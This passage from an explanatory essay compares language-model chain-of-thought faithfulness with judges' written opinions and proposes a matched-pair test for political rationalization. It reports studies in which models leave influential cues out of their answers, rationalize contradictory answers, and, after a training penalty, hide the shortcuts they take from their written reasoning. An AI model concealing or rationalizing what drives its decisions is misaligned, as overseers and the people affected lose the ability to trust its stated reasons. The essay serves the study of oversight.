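People who see only the final answer learn much less than those who can read the reasoning. In a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the cue in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. A judicial opinion is more like the final answer, since the judge writes it for the public.

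In another test, researchers cut the model's reasoning short and ask for an answer. If the model gives the same answer after two sentences as after twenty, the later sentences probably did not affect it. But *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which used this test, cautions that reasoning written after a decision can still be faithful. Similarly, a judge may see the right result at once and then accurately write down what persuaded her.

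### Contradictory answers with an argument for each

Models also give unfaithful explanations when nobody has planted a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models on 4,834 pairs of questions in which one answer had to be yes and the other no. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered no 99% of the time when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. In the printed example, its explanation correctly placed India in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no 63% of the time, this time with the explanation that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

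The model dropped a standard it had just applied, as a selective originalist does. In other pairs, models gave different release dates for the same film so that both answers came out the same.

Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question in a pair ten times and flagged the pair only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other. The errors also had to fit a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. They flagged 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. When they collected many more answers from eight of the more faithful models, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified, so chance probably accounted for some of the flags.

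A model's explanations can still help predict its decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave other models one model's explanation of a decision and asked them to predict that model's decision in a similar case. Across eighteen models, seeing the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of prediction errors. But in 5–15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues also point out that tests using planted cues become less useful as models improve, because if a cue doesn't affect the decision, there is no influence for the explanation to disclose or omit.

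### Training that reaches the reasoning

Developers can accidentally make a model's reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) also reached the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

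In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning them in the other run.

If a company penalized a legal model for political reasoning, the model might likewise stop writing about politics without becoming any less political in its verdicts. Legal training may have a similar effect on judges, who learn not to mention in their opinions which party they felt sorry for.

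### Moral, political and legal questions

Few researchers have run such tests on moral, political or legal questions. Mayne and colleagues give one moral example, in which a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. This looks like rationalization, but each model answered each version only once, so GPT-5.2's answers may have differed by chance. Claude Opus 4.5 responded similarly, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

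*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models with matching requests about left-wing and right-wing subjects. GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam. On a scale where 100% means equally fair language for both sides, GPT-5.5 scored 38%, and the best existing model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47%. These scores measure tone, and a separate score measures helpfulness, but neither measures whether a model would decide matching legal cases alike.

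Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, come closest to directly testing whether models' stated legal reasons explain their verdicts. In one experiment, they gave models the facts of a human rights case and asked whether the state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private and family life. They then asked the same question about Article 3, which bans torture. Across all their experiments, models named the correct legal authority in 67–100% of answers. But changing the article changed the verdict in only 31–59% of cases, depending on the model. Rewording the question without changing its meaning changed 14–23% of verdicts, so some of the changes seen when the article was switched were probably due to instability rather than the law.

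Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a model's naming an authority is weak evidence that its verdict depends on that authority. A state can violate both articles or neither, and a faithful model would then give the same verdict for each, so the figures overstate the problem. They therefore prefer cases in which the correct answers differ. In a second experiment, they replaced the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text alone, and at most 22% of answers changed. This result is harder to interpret, because a model that could work out the legal point from the surrounding text was right to keep its answer.

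### A matched-pair test

None of these studies tests whether a model's political leanings explain its decisions when it cites an interpretive method. A researcher could test this with pairs of cases that the method treats alike but in which the same ruling would favour opposite political sides.

Suppose Congress orders local police to help enforce a federal law. In one version the law restricts guns, and a conservative county objects. In the other it concerns immigration, and a liberal city objects. A researcher gives a language model each version in a separate conversation and tells it to decide whether the Constitution originally let Congress give orders to local officers, and to explain its answer. If the method constrains the model, the model will rule for both challengers or for neither. If the model is rationalizing, it might rule for the city and against the county, and cite original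 meaning both times.

The table shows how four invented models might decide 100 such pairs. The last row gives the number of verdicts, out of 100, that change when the researcher rewords a case without changing its politics.

| | Constrained | Liberal | Unstable | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both versions | 96 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Only the liberal challenger wins | 2 | 24 | 15 | 15 |
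| Only the conservative challenger wins | 2 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Verdicts that change after neutral rewording | 4 | 12 | 30 | 4 |

The last three models each give different verdicts within 30 pairs, but for different reasons. The unstable model changes its verdict just as often when the politics stay the same, so its 30 split pairs are no evidence of political bias. Instability alone would split about 12 of the liberal model's pairs, roughly six in each direction. The liberal challenger won 18 more of the split pairs than the conservative one, and chance would produce a difference that large only about 0.1% of the time.

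Even for the liberal model, one split pair proves little, because instability probably explains about six of the 24 pairs in which only the liberal challenger won. The researcher would have to run each version many times to find out which ones.

The mixed model shows why counting liberal and conservative wins is not enough. Its split pairs favour liberals and conservatives about equally, but its decisions are far too stable for the splits to be random. It might hold political views that don't fit on a left-right scale, favouring gun owners in some pairs and immigrants in others.

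The researcher can then read the opinions in the split pairs. A model that writes that it ruled for the city because it supports immigration is biased but candid. A rationalizing model might instead require overwhelming historical evidence from the county and accept slight evidence from the city. The judge in the bartender case can change the result in the same way, by changing the standard of proof.

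The pairs would be hard to write. Legal experts might say that the history of immigration law differs from that of gun law, so experts of different political views should check each pair before the model sees it. Courts have largely settled the question about local police, but a real test would need questions that a model can't answer from memory. About half the pairs should have history that favours the challenger, because otherwise a model could pass by always ruling for the government. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025), which compares statements that differ only in the party or leader they name, also repeats each question and records refusals, which are useful precautions.

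The researcher should also run the pairs without naming a method. Suppose the liberal challenger wins 40 more of the split pairs than the conservative one when the model has no method, but only 18 more when it has to follow original meaning. The method would then have constrained the model's ideology, even though the model still rationalizes in some cases.

### Judges and models

Researchers can't test an individual judge this way, because she would remember the first case when she decided the second. They can give the two versions to different groups of judges, as Kahan and colleagues did, but this shows how judges behave on average, not whether a particular judge's reasons are sincere. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment with a war crimes appeal, the defendant's personal characteristics affected decisions much as a planted cue would, and the judges' written reasons never mentioned them.

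Judges face checks that language models usually don't. Colleagues can dissent, higher courts can reverse them, and their published opinions apply to later parties whom the judges may like less. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), Scalia wrote for the Court that Congress could not make sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. Cities have since relied on that decision to justify refusing to help enforce immigration law, and a judge who rules against them has to explain in public why their case is different. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) notes that people can contest or appeal an institution's interpretation of an unclear term, but usually have no such procedure for a language model's interpretation.

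These checks are better at exposing weak reasons than insincere ones. A dissent can show that the majority got the history wrong, but not that the majority would have voted the same way without the historical argument.

A model is easier to check if a researcher can run it repeatedly, because she can change one fact, erase the model's memory of the earlier case and compare thousands of verdicts.

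A single opinion from a model may be harder to check than one from a judge. Kunda's motivated reasoners and Duncan Kennedy's imaginary judge both need a respectable argument for the result they want. A model that can quickly write a competent opinion for either side will usually be able to produce such an argument. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful legal explanation can look principled while hiding bias or arbitrariness.

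Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work partly outside the usual written steps. Researchers running planted-cue tests would then have less reasoning to examine. Matched pairs would still reveal political bias, because they require only the verdicts. But a person who loses a case decided by a model sees only one verdict and the reasons for it, so she would have to rely on someone else to run the other version of the case.
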